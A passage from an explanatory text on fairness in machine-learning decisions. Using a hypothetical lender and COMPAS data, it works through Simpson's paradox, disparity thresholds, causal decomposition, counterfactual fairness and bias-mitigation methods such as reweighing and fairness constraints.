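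The direction of this error is hard to determine. Police are more likely to arrest members of racial minorities for offences such as drug crimes, where officers choose whom to stop and search, but this pattern does not seem to hold for violent crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines police records of violent incidents with one offender and one victim, from 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest in 56% of cases with a White offender and 42% of cases with a Black offender. The gap was wide for aggravated assault (62% against 44%) and robbery (36% against 19%), and small for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%). These figures cover only crimes known to the police, and the study could not establish how far race itself affected arrests, because its estimates changed with the sample of crimes.

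Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reject the defence based on base rates. They argue that reliable figures exist only for arrests, and say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. Their argument is too sweeping for violent crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that, for these crimes, the racial make-up of offenders in victims' reports is close to that in arrests. The argument is more persuasive for ProPublica's main analysis, which also counted arrests for lesser offences.

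The ProPublica data have nonetheless become a standard test for new fairness methods. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) repeats advice against this use, because results without context could mislead the wider debate on criminal justice. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges similar objections, including doubts about how the data record race, but uses the data anyway so readers can compare its method with an earlier one.

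### How totals mislead

A comparison between whole groups can point in the opposite direction from comparisons within their parts. Suppose the lender offers secured loans, which are easy to get, and unsecured loans, which are hard to get. Its approvals could break down like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Secured loans | 324 of 450 (72%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Unsecured loans | 36 of 150 (24%) | 96 of 320 (30%) |
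| All loans | 360 of 600 (60%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

Group B has a higher approval rate for each type of loan but a lower rate overall, because most of its members apply for the type that the model usually rejects. This reversal is called *Simpson's paradox*. The best-known case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. In the six largest departments together, 44% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants got in, but women had the higher admission rate in four of the six. Their overall rate was lower because more women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

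In a related pattern, *Yule's effect*, groups have similar outcomes within each part of the data but different outcomes overall. Fogliato and colleagues found an example in arrests for simple assault in Tennessee. Police in Memphis made arrests in 26% of cases, and 89% of offenders were Black. Police in the Nashville area made arrests in 54% of cases, and 57% of offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, yet combining the two areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points between the two groups.

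A more detailed comparison can also hide a problem. The district-only model described earlier treated both groups identically within each district, yet it approved 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and district was only a proxy for group. Whether to compare people within districts, departments or types of loan therefore depends on whether that factor is a legitimate reason for different outcomes. Regoli and colleagues note that it remains an open question why women applied to Berkeley's more competitive departments.

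Checking one attribute at a time can also miss unequal treatment of people with particular combinations of attributes. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each combination of sex and group (A or B). It approves 80 men and 40 women in group A, and 40 men and 80 women in group B. The approval rate is 60% for each group and each sex, so checking group and sex separately shows no disparity. Kearns and colleagues called this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a chosen result.

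Checking every combination soon becomes difficult. The six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes in the COMPAS data give 36 combinations, many with few people. Kearns and colleagues addressed this by multiplying each subgroup's disparity by its share of the population. But a 40-point gap for 2% of the population then scores 0.008, less than a 2-point gap for half the population, which scores 0.01.

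### When a gap is large enough to matter

A common cutoff is the *four-fifths rule* (the "80 percent rule" mentioned earlier), which comes from US employment guidance. It treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, so the lender's ratio of 0.67 fails.

The four-fifths rule concerns a ratio, but some researchers, including Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, apply it as a maximum difference of 20 percentage points. The lender's gap is exactly 20 points, so it just passes as a difference. The two versions can disagree. For example, approval rates of 10% and 5% differ by only 5 points, but their ratio is 0.5, well below the required 0.8. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. Approval rates of 95% and 76% satisfy the rule, but the refusal rates are 5% and 24%,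 so one group is refused nearly five times as often.

The US agency responsible for the rule added caveats that people often overlook, according to Regoli and colleagues. A smaller disparity may still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it comes from a small sample.

Another approach, from the US court case *Castaneda v. Partida*, is to check whether the actual number differs from the expected number by more than "two or three" standard deviations. Group B makes up 40% of the lender's borrowers, so if approval had nothing to do with group, about 208 of the 520 approvals would go to group B, but only 160 did. The standard deviation is √(520 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 11.2, so the shortfall is 4.3 standard deviations, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

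### Small groups and sampling error

A *confidence interval* shows how precisely a sample measures a disparity. For approval rates r₁ and r₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the usual 95% interval for the gap is:

(r₁ − r₂) ± 1.96 × √[r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂]

For the lender, the square root is √(0.24/600 + 0.24/400) = 0.032, so the gap is 20 points, give or take 6.2. If the records are a fair sample of future borrowers, the true gap is probably between about 14 and 26 points.

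Suppose group B includes 20 women over 60 and the model approves 8 of them. Their approval rate is also 40%, so the gap with group A is again 20 points, but the interval now runs from −2 to 42, which is consistent with either a severe disadvantage or none.

Ferrara and colleagues, whose paper is part of Ferrara's 2026 thesis, replace the fixed cutoff with a statistical test that adapts to the size of the group. They compare a subgroup with everyone else and count the people approved and refused on each side. If all four counts are at least 30, they use the interval above. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method:

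1. Start from a neutral assumption about the rates, equivalent to adding one person to each of the four counts.
2. Use the counts to generate many plausible sets of approval rates.
3. Calculate the gap for each set and keep the middle 95% of the results.

In either case, the test reports a violation only if the interval excludes zero. The Bayesian interval for the 20 women compared with group A runs from roughly −2 to 39 points, so the test reports no violation.

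The researchers trained models on COMPAS and US census data, randomly splitting each data set into training and test records 20 times. For one small COMPAS subgroup, a fixed cutoff of 10 points indicated unfairness in about half of the splits, whereas the new test gave the same result in all of them. For a large subgroup in the census data, the new test detected a gap of less than 10 points that the cutoff missed.

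Some groups are too small for the test to report a disadvantage, whatever their results. If the model refuses half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least 9 refusals before the test reports a disadvantage. If it refuses 90%, a group in which everyone is refused must have at least 35 members, because a smaller group could too easily be refused entirely by chance. Ferrara calls this range the "no-power zone". A finding of "no violation" there means only that there is too little data to tell whether the group is disadvantaged, and the people in these groups may be those most at risk.

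In a very large data set, significance tests will detect gaps too small to matter, so an auditor must still judge whether the size of a gap is important. An auditor who tests 36 subgroups at the usual 5% level without correcting for the number of tests should also expect one or two false alarms, even if the model treats everyone equally.

Chance in training can also affect group error rates. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that each group's error rates varied radically between individual models trained on the COMPAS data. Averaging many models cut the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8 and 3 percentage points. Differences found by comparing only a few models may therefore be due to chance. The formula still applies after averaging, so if base rates differ between groups and false positive rates are nearly equal, the predictive values or the true positive rates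 must differ.

### More than two groups or outcomes

Many decisions have more than two possible outcomes. Suppose a lender can offer a standard rate, offer a high rate or refuse. In group A, 50% of applicants are offered the standard rate, 10% are offered the high rate and 40% are refused. In group B, the figures are 20%, 40% and 40%. An auditor who compares only approvals with refusals finds 60% approved in both groups and misses that group B is offered the high rate more often.

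*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) shows that forcing data into two categories in this way distorts the results. It extends the standard measures to any number of outcomes and groups, including combined groups such as older women, and provides open-source software to calculate these measures. Demographic parity and predictive parity carry over, but equality of opportunity does not, because it relies on a single favourable outcome. The paper instead compares how often the model is right for each true outcome and how often it makes each type of mistake.

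With two outcomes and unequal base rates, a useful model cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. Grazioso and colleagues show that with three or more outcomes it can, under very specific conditions. For example, a model may be good at spotting defaulters but unable to tell borrowers who repay early from those who repay on time. If the groups differ only in their mix of early and on-time repayers, they will receive each decision at the same rate and have the same error rates.

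### Evidence of wrongdoing or a reason to investigate

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai treat the COMPAS disparities as evidence that the tool is biased. Using causal methods, they conclude that race causes higher scores and that common models worsen the bias in the data. The second conclusion is weaker as a claim about COMPAS because they describe ProPublica's file as the tool's training data, when ProPublica assembled it from scores that COMPAS had already produced. Training new models on that file therefore shows how such data can affect a model, but it doesn't show how Northpointe built COMPAS.

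Regoli and colleagues, by contrast, see measures at best as a way to start thinking about how a disparity arose, never as conclusive evidence about discrimination. COMPAS also gives some support to this view, since unequal base rates would have produced unequal error rates in any imperfect tool with equal predictive values. But investigators who always ask for more explanation may leave the affected people waiting indefinitely.

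Under European Union law, as Grazioso and colleagues describe it, a statistical disparity does not prove discrimination, but it can help establish a presumption of it. The organisation must then show that it did not break equal treatment rules. If the lender had to explain its unequal false positive rates, it could cite Chouldechova's formula. But the formula uses the base rates without explaining them, so the lender would still have to explain why only 40% of group B are recorded as having repaid.

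## Causal models of how a disparity arises

The lender's records show gaps in approval and repayment, but not what caused them. A *causal model* is a proposed explanation that lists the relevant facts about people and specifies which facts help to determine which others. A *causal graph* is a drawing of the model, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

### Three routes from group to decision

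Suppose the lender's graph has five variables: group, district, income, repayment and decision. They are connected as follows:

- **Group → income.** Employers pay members of group B less.
- **Group ↔ district.** Past housing segregation left most of group A in the north and most of group B in the south. The double-headed arrow means that the two variables share a cause outside the graph.
- **Income → repayment.** People with higher incomes repay more often.
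- **Group, district and income → decision.** The lender's model uses all three.

An applicant's own repayment has no arrow to the decision because it comes later.

Group and decision are connected in three ways. The *direct* path is the arrow from group to decision. The *indirect* path runs through income, a *mediator*, which group affects and which in turn affects the decision. The *spurious* path runs through district, a *confounder*, which is associated with group but not caused by it. "Spurious" means only that group is not the cause, and people in the south still lose loans through this path.

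*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) explains that the missing arrows are the strongest assumptions. A missing arrow rules out an effect, while an arrow only allows for one that may turn out to be zero. This graph has no arrow from district to income, so it excludes the possibility that jobs in the north pay more.

### Splitting the 20-point gap

Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B have high incomes, in both districts. As before, 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north. The model approves 18% of low-income applicants from group B in the south. A high income adds 50 percentage points to the chance of approval, living in the north adds 10, and belonging to group A adds 4. These figures give the earlier approval rates of 60% for group A and 40% for group B.

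The gap can then be split by changing group B's circumstances one at a time:

| Group B's circumstances | Approval rate | Increase | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | 40% | | |
| The model treats them as group A | 44% | 4 points | Direct |
| They also have the incomes they would have had in group A | 54% | 10 points | Indirect |
| They also live where group A lives | 60% | 6 points | Spurious |

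In the formulas, Ŷ_A is the decision a person would receive as a member of group A. Ŷ_(A, income B) is the decision they would receive if the model treated them as a member of group A but they kept the income of a member of group B.

- Direct effect: P(Ŷ_(A, income B) = 1 | G = B) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) = 44% − 40%
- Indirect effect: P(Ŷ_A = 1 | G = B) − P(Ŷ_(A, income B) = 1 | G = B) = 54% − 44%
- Spurious effect: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − P(Ŷ_A = 1 | G = B) = 60% − 54%

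The order of the first two changes doesn't matter here, because each factor adds a fixed amount. It would matter if the model favoured group A only among people with high incomes, say by 10 points. The direct effect would then be 4 points at group B's actual incomes, 40% of which are high, and 6 points at the incomes its members would have had in group A, 60% of which are high. Plečko and Bareinboim average the two results.

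An indirect effect can also combine several processes, so it doesn't separate fair influences from unfair ones, as *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out. A *path-specific effect* separates them by changing the group along chosen paths only. Suppose lower pay for the same work accounts for 6 of the 10 indirect points, and shorter working hours account for the other 4. To isolate the 6 points, an analyst gives members of group B the pay rates of group A but leaves their hours unchanged. Whether the remaining 4 points are acceptable may depend on why members of group B work shorter hours. Some may prefer to, while others may be unable to find childcare.

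### From a gap to a legal question

Plečko and Bareinboim developed this kind of decomposition into a general method. Their *standard fairness model* sorts variables into four categories: the sensitive attribute, confounders, mediators and the outcome. An analyst doesn't have to work out how the variables within a category affect each other, which makes the graph much easier to draw.

They connect the direct effect with *disparate treatment*, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and the other two effects with *disparate impact*. The analyst first tests whether the direct effect is zero. Someone then decides which mediators or confounders the organisation may use out of *business necessity*, and the analyst tests the effects that that decision does not excuse.

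One version of the Berkeley admissions case compares two possible explanations for a gap between men's and women's admission rates. In the first model, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, while other departments admit 10%. Men's overall admission rate is 59% and women's is 45%, although no department considers sex. In the second model, every department admits 24% of men and 10% of women. The gap is 14 points in both models, but the university discriminates directly only in the second.

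Real data are harder to interpret. Plečko and Bareinboim analysed 2018 census data on US government employees, in which men earned $14,000 a year more than women on average. They estimated a direct effect of $9,980 and took it as evidence of disparate treatment. But a direct effect includes everything that does not pass through a recorded mediator, so it may partly reflect unrecorded differences between jobs. The published components also add up to about $16,800 under the paper's own formula, rather than $14,000, so the exact split is doubtful.

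A model can have no overall gap between groups while direct, indirect and spurious effects remain, because these effects can have opposite signs and cancel out. Plečko and Bareinboim trained models on the COMPAS data with three standard mitigation methods, all designed to equalise the rate of high-risk predictions across racial groups. All three methods substantially reduced the gap but did not reliably remove the three effects. They also proved that, for a broad class of linear models, the most accurate prediction with no overall gap almost never has all three effects at zero.

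### The same person in another group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, apply causal models to individuals. Their criterion, *counterfactual fairness*, requires that a person would have received the same prediction as a member of a different group. For a person in group B with features x:

P(Ŷ_A(U) = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(Ŷ_B(U) = 1 | X = x, G = B)

Here U stands for background factors that group does not affect. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least $40,000, and incomes equal $30,000 plus U in group B and $38,000 plus U in group A. An applicant from group B earns $35,000. The calculation has three steps:

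1. **Abduction.** Use the facts to infer the background factors. Here U is $5,000.
2. **Action.** Change the person's group to A and leave U alone.
3. **Prediction.** Work out the consequences. The applicant would earn $43,000 and get the loan.

The refusal is therefore counterfactually unfair, even though the rule does not use group as an input. The simplest remedy is to use only information that group does not affect. If the lender judged people by U, it would treat this applicant like someone in group A who earns $43,000.

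That may cost the lender money, since the two applicants may not be equally able to repay. Kusner and colleagues accept this. They think even perfect knowledge of who will default would be an unfair basis for lending if, for example, prejudiced employers had caused some of the defaults. They also argue that the conflict between fairness measures becomes irrelevant, because the new prediction target has the same base rate in every group. But the lender still loses money when borrowers actually default, and Chouldechova's formula still applies to those defaults.

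Counterfactual fairness sometimes requires using a sensitive attribute. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at car colour overcharges that group. If the insurer also knows race, it can use a simple linear model to subtract the part of the preference that is unrelated to aggressive driving.

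Plečko and Bareinboim object that the criterion depends only on a person's total result, so two opposing effects can cancel out undetected. In their example, a company's female employees perform better than the men and deserve higher pay, but a biased manager underpays them by exactly the extra amount they deserve. Each woman earns what she would have earned as a man, so the salaries are counterfactually fair despite the manager's discrimination.

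The criterion also permits any rule that uses only variables not caused by group membership. The district-only model described earlier therefore passes if the graph treats district as a confounder, even though the model approves far more of group A. Kusner and colleagues suggest that causes of a protected attribute should normally be protected too. Plečko and Bareinboim reply that this would require measuring all the historical causes of segregation, which is rarely possible.

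### What the data cannot settle

These calculations depend on the graph being correct, and even the place of district in it is debatable. In an example about policing, Kusner and colleagues treat location as an effect of race because housing is segregated, while Plečko and Bareinboim list postcodes among the confounders. If the lender drew an arrow from group to district, the 6 spurious points would become indirect and the district-only model would fail counterfactual fairness, even though the records would be the same. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) warns that an idea of fairness that conflicts with the actual causes can lead to undesirable outcomes.

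The usual calculation also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both a mediator and the decision. Suppose loan officers make the decisions, and family wealth affects income like this:

| Family wealth | Share of each group | Income in group A | Income in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 40% | High | High |
| Middling | 20% | High | Low |
| Poor | 40% | Low | Low |

The officers might look only at income and approve 70% of people with high incomes and 20% of those with low incomes. Or they might ignore income and look at family background, approving 70% of people from rich families and 20% from poor ones. Among people from families in between, they would approve 70% of group A and 20% of group B. Either way, the lender would record approval rates of 70% for high incomes and 20% for low ones, and overall rates of 50% for group A and 40% for group B. The 10-point gap is entirely indirect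 in the first case and entirely direct in the second.

To find out which explanation is right, the lender could give officers applications that differ only in income. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help. If an experiment is impossible, the lender can calculate a range of possible values for each effect. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) mentions this option, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies it to counterfactual measures.

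More detailed questions need stronger assumptions. Regoli and colleagues explain that measures for small groups or individuals can reveal effects that cancel out in an average, but are less likely to be computable from observational data. In Plečko and Bareinboim's example, which resembles fairness gerrymandering, a company favours men among younger applicants and women among older ones. Separate estimates by age would expose this, but the effect on a single applicant usually can't be calculated even with the correct graph, because nobody observes the same person as both a man and a woman.

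Finally, someone has to judge which paths are acceptable, because the graph doesn't determine this. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* requires the effect of every path outside the business necessity set to be zero. If the lender may use income but not district or group, it must remove 10 of the 20 points. If it may also use district, it must remove only 4, although this would be hard to defend because district does not predict repayment within either group. If the lender may not benefit from employers' discrimination, it must remove the effect of the income path too, so approval rates must be equal.

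### Three algorithms, three graphs

*Causal discovery* algorithms estimate the graph from the data. They use patterns such as two variables that are related overall but unrelated among people who share a third characteristic. Several graphs can fit the same patterns. For example, a correlation between income and health fits an arrow in either direction.

In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three well-known algorithms on the UCI Adult data, US census records that researchers often use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The PC algorithm tests which variables are independent of each other and removes the links between them. GES searches for the graph with the best score. FCI resembles PC but allows for unrecorded common causes.

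| Algorithm | Paths to salary |
|---|---|
| PC | A direct path from sex, and several indirect ones through variables such as marital status and working hours |
| GES | A direct path from sex, but no path from race |
| FCI | A fully directed path from marital status, but none from sex, race or age |

GES found no path from race to income, so an analyst who used only GES might conclude that race had no effect. But the path may be missing only because the data lack direct information about discrimination, inherited wealth and unequal access to education. FCI left most of the relationships unresolved, which is probably the most realistic result for data with so many omissions.

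Zanna and colleagues offer the comparison as an illustration and do not assess which graph is most plausible. Background knowledge can rule out some errors, since a salary cannot change someone's age. Their results still show that an analyst's choice of algorithm can determine which explanations they consider in an audit.

They propose recording this uncertainty in a *Causal Card*, a short document that accompanies a claim about fairness. It builds on existing forms of documentation for data and models, but describes the reasoning behind one causal claim. The lender's card might look like this:

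| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Context and claim | Loan approvals: 10 points of the gap arise because employers pay group B less |
| Causal representation | One graph, drawn by the lender's analysts |
| Assumptions and omissions | The records do not include education or occupation |
| Stability and contestability | Differences in education could account for some of the 10 points |
| Status of the claim | Assumption-sensitive (the other options are "stable" and "unresolved") |
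| Response | Collect the missing data before blaming employers, and remove the direct effect now |

The last field matters because, according to Zanna and colleagues, serious possible harm may justify extra precautions despite uncertainty. They have not tested the cards with auditors or organisations, and they offer no general rule for deciding which alternative graphs are plausible enough to consider. A lender that wanted a "stable" result could therefore compare only graphs that lead to the same conclusion.

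### Can race be a cause?

A more fundamental objection is that it makes no sense to change a person's race or sex and hold everything else fixed. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise this objection against *modularity*, the assumption that each arrow in a graph represents a separate mechanism that could change without affecting the others. Calculating direct and indirect effects depends on this assumption.

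In the Berkeley graph, sex and choice of department are separate variables, as if sex were a bodily trait that caused social effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. If expectations about suitable subjects for women are part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, removing those expectations would change the meaning of "woman". These social meanings also make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, unlike an irrational dislike of some physical feature.

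In the lender example, this argument implies that low pay and living in the south may be part of what it means to belong to group B. If so, the question of how a member of group B would have fared in group A with the same background has no clear answer.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, compare two statements about Nora, a Latina applicant who earns $40,000 and is refused a mortgage. The first is that she would have got the loan if she had earned $60,000. The second is that she would have got it if she had not been Latina. Assessing the second statement requires deciding what a non-Latina Nora would be like, including, perhaps, her family, name and neighbourhood. Different choices can lead to opposite answers. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that counterfactuals about social categories may create more problems than they solve,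 and that anyone who uses them should state these choices openly. They also cite an earlier article by Kohler-Hausmann that rejects the counterfactual model of discrimination for both law and social science.

Defenders of causal models reply that something can be a cause even if nobody can change it. Plečko and Bareinboim add that no one intends to alter a person's race, and that the calculation has a definite meaning once the model is specified. These replies answer the practical worry that race cannot be changed, but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that the model misdescribes what race and sex are.

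A better reply is to change what the decision maker perceives. The lender can resubmit each application with only the recorded group changed and count how many decisions change. This would reveal the 4-point direct effect without anyone having to imagine a different life for the applicant. Researchers do something similar when they send employers matching CVs with different names. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most interpretations of such studies repeat the same mistake about social categories. The experiment still shows that the signal changed the decision, but calling that racial discrimination requires an account of what the signal means to people.

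Another option is to divide race into components, such as skin colour, name, schooling and neighbourhood, and study each separately. The lender can ask how many more loans group B would get if its members had group A's incomes. The answer is still 10 points, and the question is about a change in wages, which a policy could conceivably bring about. But someone has to decide which components belong to race, and studying them separately may miss what they mean together.

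Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace causal graphs with *constitutive* diagrams, which show the practices, beliefs and relationships that make up a social category. *The Fairness Field Guide* reports their view that a causal diagram can simply be redrawn in this form. Such a diagram could help people argue about which practices are wrong, but it is not designed for estimating how much each practice contributes to a gap.

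### How far back the explanation goes

The lender can be most confident about the direct effect, because it controls its model and can rerun it with different inputs. The indirect and spurious effects depend on history and on facts about employers and housing that the lender can't test this way. To defend its estimates of those effects, it needs outside evidence for the arrows in the causal model, and either good reason to rule out hidden common causes or a range of estimates that allows for them.

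Even a correct causal graph can explain a disparity only through the variables it includes. In the lender's graph, 10 points of the disparity come from lower incomes and 6 from where people live, but the graph does not explain the wage gap or the segregated districts. Explaining those would require more variables, perhaps ones that describe whole communities rather than individual applicants. A process that produces a disparity is a source of unfairness only if there is also a reason to consider the process unfair. For the income path, this depends on whether a lender should have to make up for what employers did.

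## How mitigation changes the data, the training or the outputs

Most research on mitigation concerns the training procedure. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications. Of these, 212 use methods that change the training, 123 use methods that change the data and 56 use methods that change the outputs, with some publications counted in more than one group.

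The choice among the three stages depends partly on access. A lender that buys credit scores from another company cannot retrain that company's model, but it can decide what to do with each score. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) describes changes to the data as useful for someone who has the training records but may not have the model. A credit bureau that supplies records to many lenders would be in this position.

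### Reweighing the records

The simplest change to the data is to delete the sensitive attribute. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, tried this on two sets of census records. In Dutch data, deleting sex cut the gap between the model's predictions for men and women from 34.9 to 17.9 percentage points. In US data, the gap stayed at about 16.5 points.

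Their alternative, *reweighing*, keeps every record but changes how much it counts during training. Each record gets this weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

Each record's weight is the share of records that its combination of group and label would have if the two were unrelated, divided by the share it actually has. In the lender's records, 60% of borrowers belong to group A and 52% of all borrowers repaid. If repayment were unrelated to group, members of group A who repaid would make up 0.6 × 0.52, or 31.2%, of the records. They actually make up 36%, so each gets a weight of 0.312/0.36, or about 0.87.

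| | Records | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 360 | 312 | 0.87 |
| Group A, defaulted | 240 | 288 | 1.2 |
| Group B, repaid | 160 | 208 | 1.3 |
| Group B, defaulted | 240 | 192 | 0.8 |

After weighting, the repayment rate is 52% in both groups (312 of 600 and 208 of 400), so group membership alone no longer predicts repayment. During training, a mistake about a group B member who repaid counts as 1.3 mistakes.

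Reweighing also removes the predictive value of a feature that is only a proxy for group. In the earlier district example, 57% of borrowers in the north and 45% in the south repaid, only because the two districts had different mixes of groups. With the weights, the rate is 52% in both districts, so a model that uses only district predicts the same repayment rate for every applicant.

Reweighing guarantees equal repayment rates across groups in the weighted training data, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will approve the groups at equal rates. It has much less effect on the role of a feature that predicts repayment within each group. Suppose the lender's original model approved only people with a high income, 360 in group A and 160 in group B. The weights lower the repayment rate among high earners from 80% to 79% and leave the rate among low earners at about 22%. A model trained on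 the weighted records would therefore still approve only the high earners, and the approval rates would still be 60% in group A and 40% in group B.

Kamiran and Calders also offered two variants. Some learning algorithms cannot use weights, so *sampling* repeats or drops records until each combination has its expected number. *Massaging* changes labels instead. The number to change in each group is the gap in repayment rates times the product of the group sizes, divided by the total:

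0.2 × 600 × 400 / 1,000 = 48

The lender would relabel 48 repaid loans in group A as defaults and 48 defaults in group B as repaid. To limit the loss of accuracy, it would choose the cases that were hardest to classify with a preliminary model.

Other methods change the features. Hort and colleagues describe one that moves the groups' values closer together while keeping each person's rank within their group. The lender could replace the income of someone at group B's 70th percentile with a figure nearer to group A's 70th percentile. If the lender matched the two groups' incomes fully, both groups would have the same share of high earners in the data, which would close the approval gap that reweighing left open. But the lender would then treat some people as though they earned more than they do, and might misjudge what they can repay.

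Whether such changes make the data more accurate depends on why the groups differ. Kamiran and Calders had in mind cases such as hiring records that reflect an employer's prejudice, or surveys in which interviewers interpreted the same question differently. If stricter reporting lowered group B's recorded repayment rate, the weights may bring the records closer to the truth. But if lower wages reduced the rate, the weighted records understate the lender's risk. Kamiran and Calders could not tell from accuracy figures which explanation applied, because they measured accuracy against the labels they suspected of bias. They defended this choice by arguing that any other standard would have required them to assume which labels were wrong.

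They also proved that enforcing demographic parity lowers accuracy even when predictions are perfect. If the total number of approvals stays the same, each percentage point taken off the gap in approval rates lowers accuracy by 2 × P(A) × P(B) points. For the lender this is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48, so closing the 20-point gap lowers accuracy by 9.6 points. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would have to refuse 48 people in group A who would repay and approve 48 in group B who would default.

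Reweighing is easy to adopt. It requires group labels for the people in the training records but not for new applicants, and it works with any algorithm that accepts weights. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, includes it.

### Representations that hide the group

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replaced each person's record with a *representation*, a new description designed to keep useful information but hide the person's group. They imagined that an impartial party would create the representations, and a company would see only these when building models for its own purposes.

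Their method uses *prototypes*, which are imaginary typical applicants. It converts each record into a set of probabilities, one for each prototype, with higher probabilities for the prototypes that the person resembles most. Training moves the prototypes around to make this total as small as possible:

L = A_z × L_z + A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y

- **L_z** is the difference between the groups' average probabilities, added up over all the prototypes.
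- **L_x** is the error made in reconstructing people's original records from the prototypes.
- **L_y** is the error made in predicting the label.

The constants A_z, A_x and A_y set the importance of each goal.

A person's predicted score is the average of the prototypes' scores, weighted by that person's probabilities. If L_z is zero, the two groups therefore have the same average score, but their approval rates can still differ. Suppose there are two prototypes, with scores of 80% and 20%. Everyone in group A has a 50% probability of matching each prototype and scores 50%. In group B, half the people have a 90% probability of matching the high-scoring prototype and score 74%, while the other half have a 10% probability and score 26%. Both groups average 50%, but a company that approves everyone scoring above 40% would approve all of group A and only half of group B. A company that saw these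 probabilities could also work out everyone's group.

The impartial party could prevent this by assigning each person to a single prototype at random, according to their probabilities, and revealing only that prototype. Any rule based on the prototype would approve both groups equally often, but the company would have less information about each applicant.

Someone also has to choose the fairness measure before knowing how others will use the representation. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) studied third parties with unknown goals and found that the choice of training objective was crucial to fair predictions later. They matched this objective to the desired fairness measure. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, warn that changing the data can also make models harder to interpret. For example, a refused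 applicant may learn little from being told which prototype they resemble.

### Penalties and constraints

In-processing requires control over how the model learns. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average error, and the most direct way to include fairness is to add a penalty:

loss(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ × gap(f)

Here ℓ is the error on one record, n is the number of records, and gap(f) is the disparity that model f produces. The number λ sets how much disparity matters compared with error. Suppose the lender is choosing between its original model and two alternatives:

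| | Error rate | Approval gap | Loss if λ = 0.1 | Loss if λ = 0.3 | Loss if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.8% | 20 points | **22.8** | 26.8 | 40.8 |
| Second model | 23% | 8 points | 23.8 | **25.4** | 31 |
| Third model | 27% | 0 points | 27 | 27 | **27** |

As λ rises, the model with the lowest loss changes from the original to the second and then to the third. The lender cannot know in advance how large a gap a given λ will leave, so it usually has to try several values. It can avoid this by using a *constraint*, which means setting the largest acceptable gap and looking for the most accurate model within it.

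Both approaches are technically difficult because many training methods improve a model through tiny adjustments, while an approval rate changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold. Researchers therefore often substitute an easier condition, such as no correlation between group and score. As in the prototype example, a model can meet such a condition and still approve the groups at different rates.

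### A game over prices

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found a way to enforce the actual constraint with almost any learning algorithm. They describe training as a game between a learner, which chooses the model, and a second algorithm, which sets prices for violating the constraints. The two work on the same quantity:

L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ λₖ × (gapₖ(Q) − cₖ)

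Q is a model or a random mixture of models, cₖ is the largest disparity that constraint k allows, and λₖ is the weight of the penalty for exceeding it. The learner chooses Q to minimize L, while a second player chooses the weights λₖ to maximize it. When neither can do better by changing its own choice, Q is the most accurate mixture that satisfies the constraints.

The learner doesn't need to know anything about fairness. Each round is an ordinary training run in which every mistake costs 1 and every approval carries a charge or a discount that depends on the person's group. Suppose the lender's model uses only district, and the lender will accept a gap of 20 points between approval rates. The game could go as follows:

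1. With no charges, the learner approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south. This covers 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 60 points.
2. The price-setter adds a charge for each approval in group A and a discount for each approval in group B. Group A is 1.5 times as large, so the discount is 1.5 times the charge.
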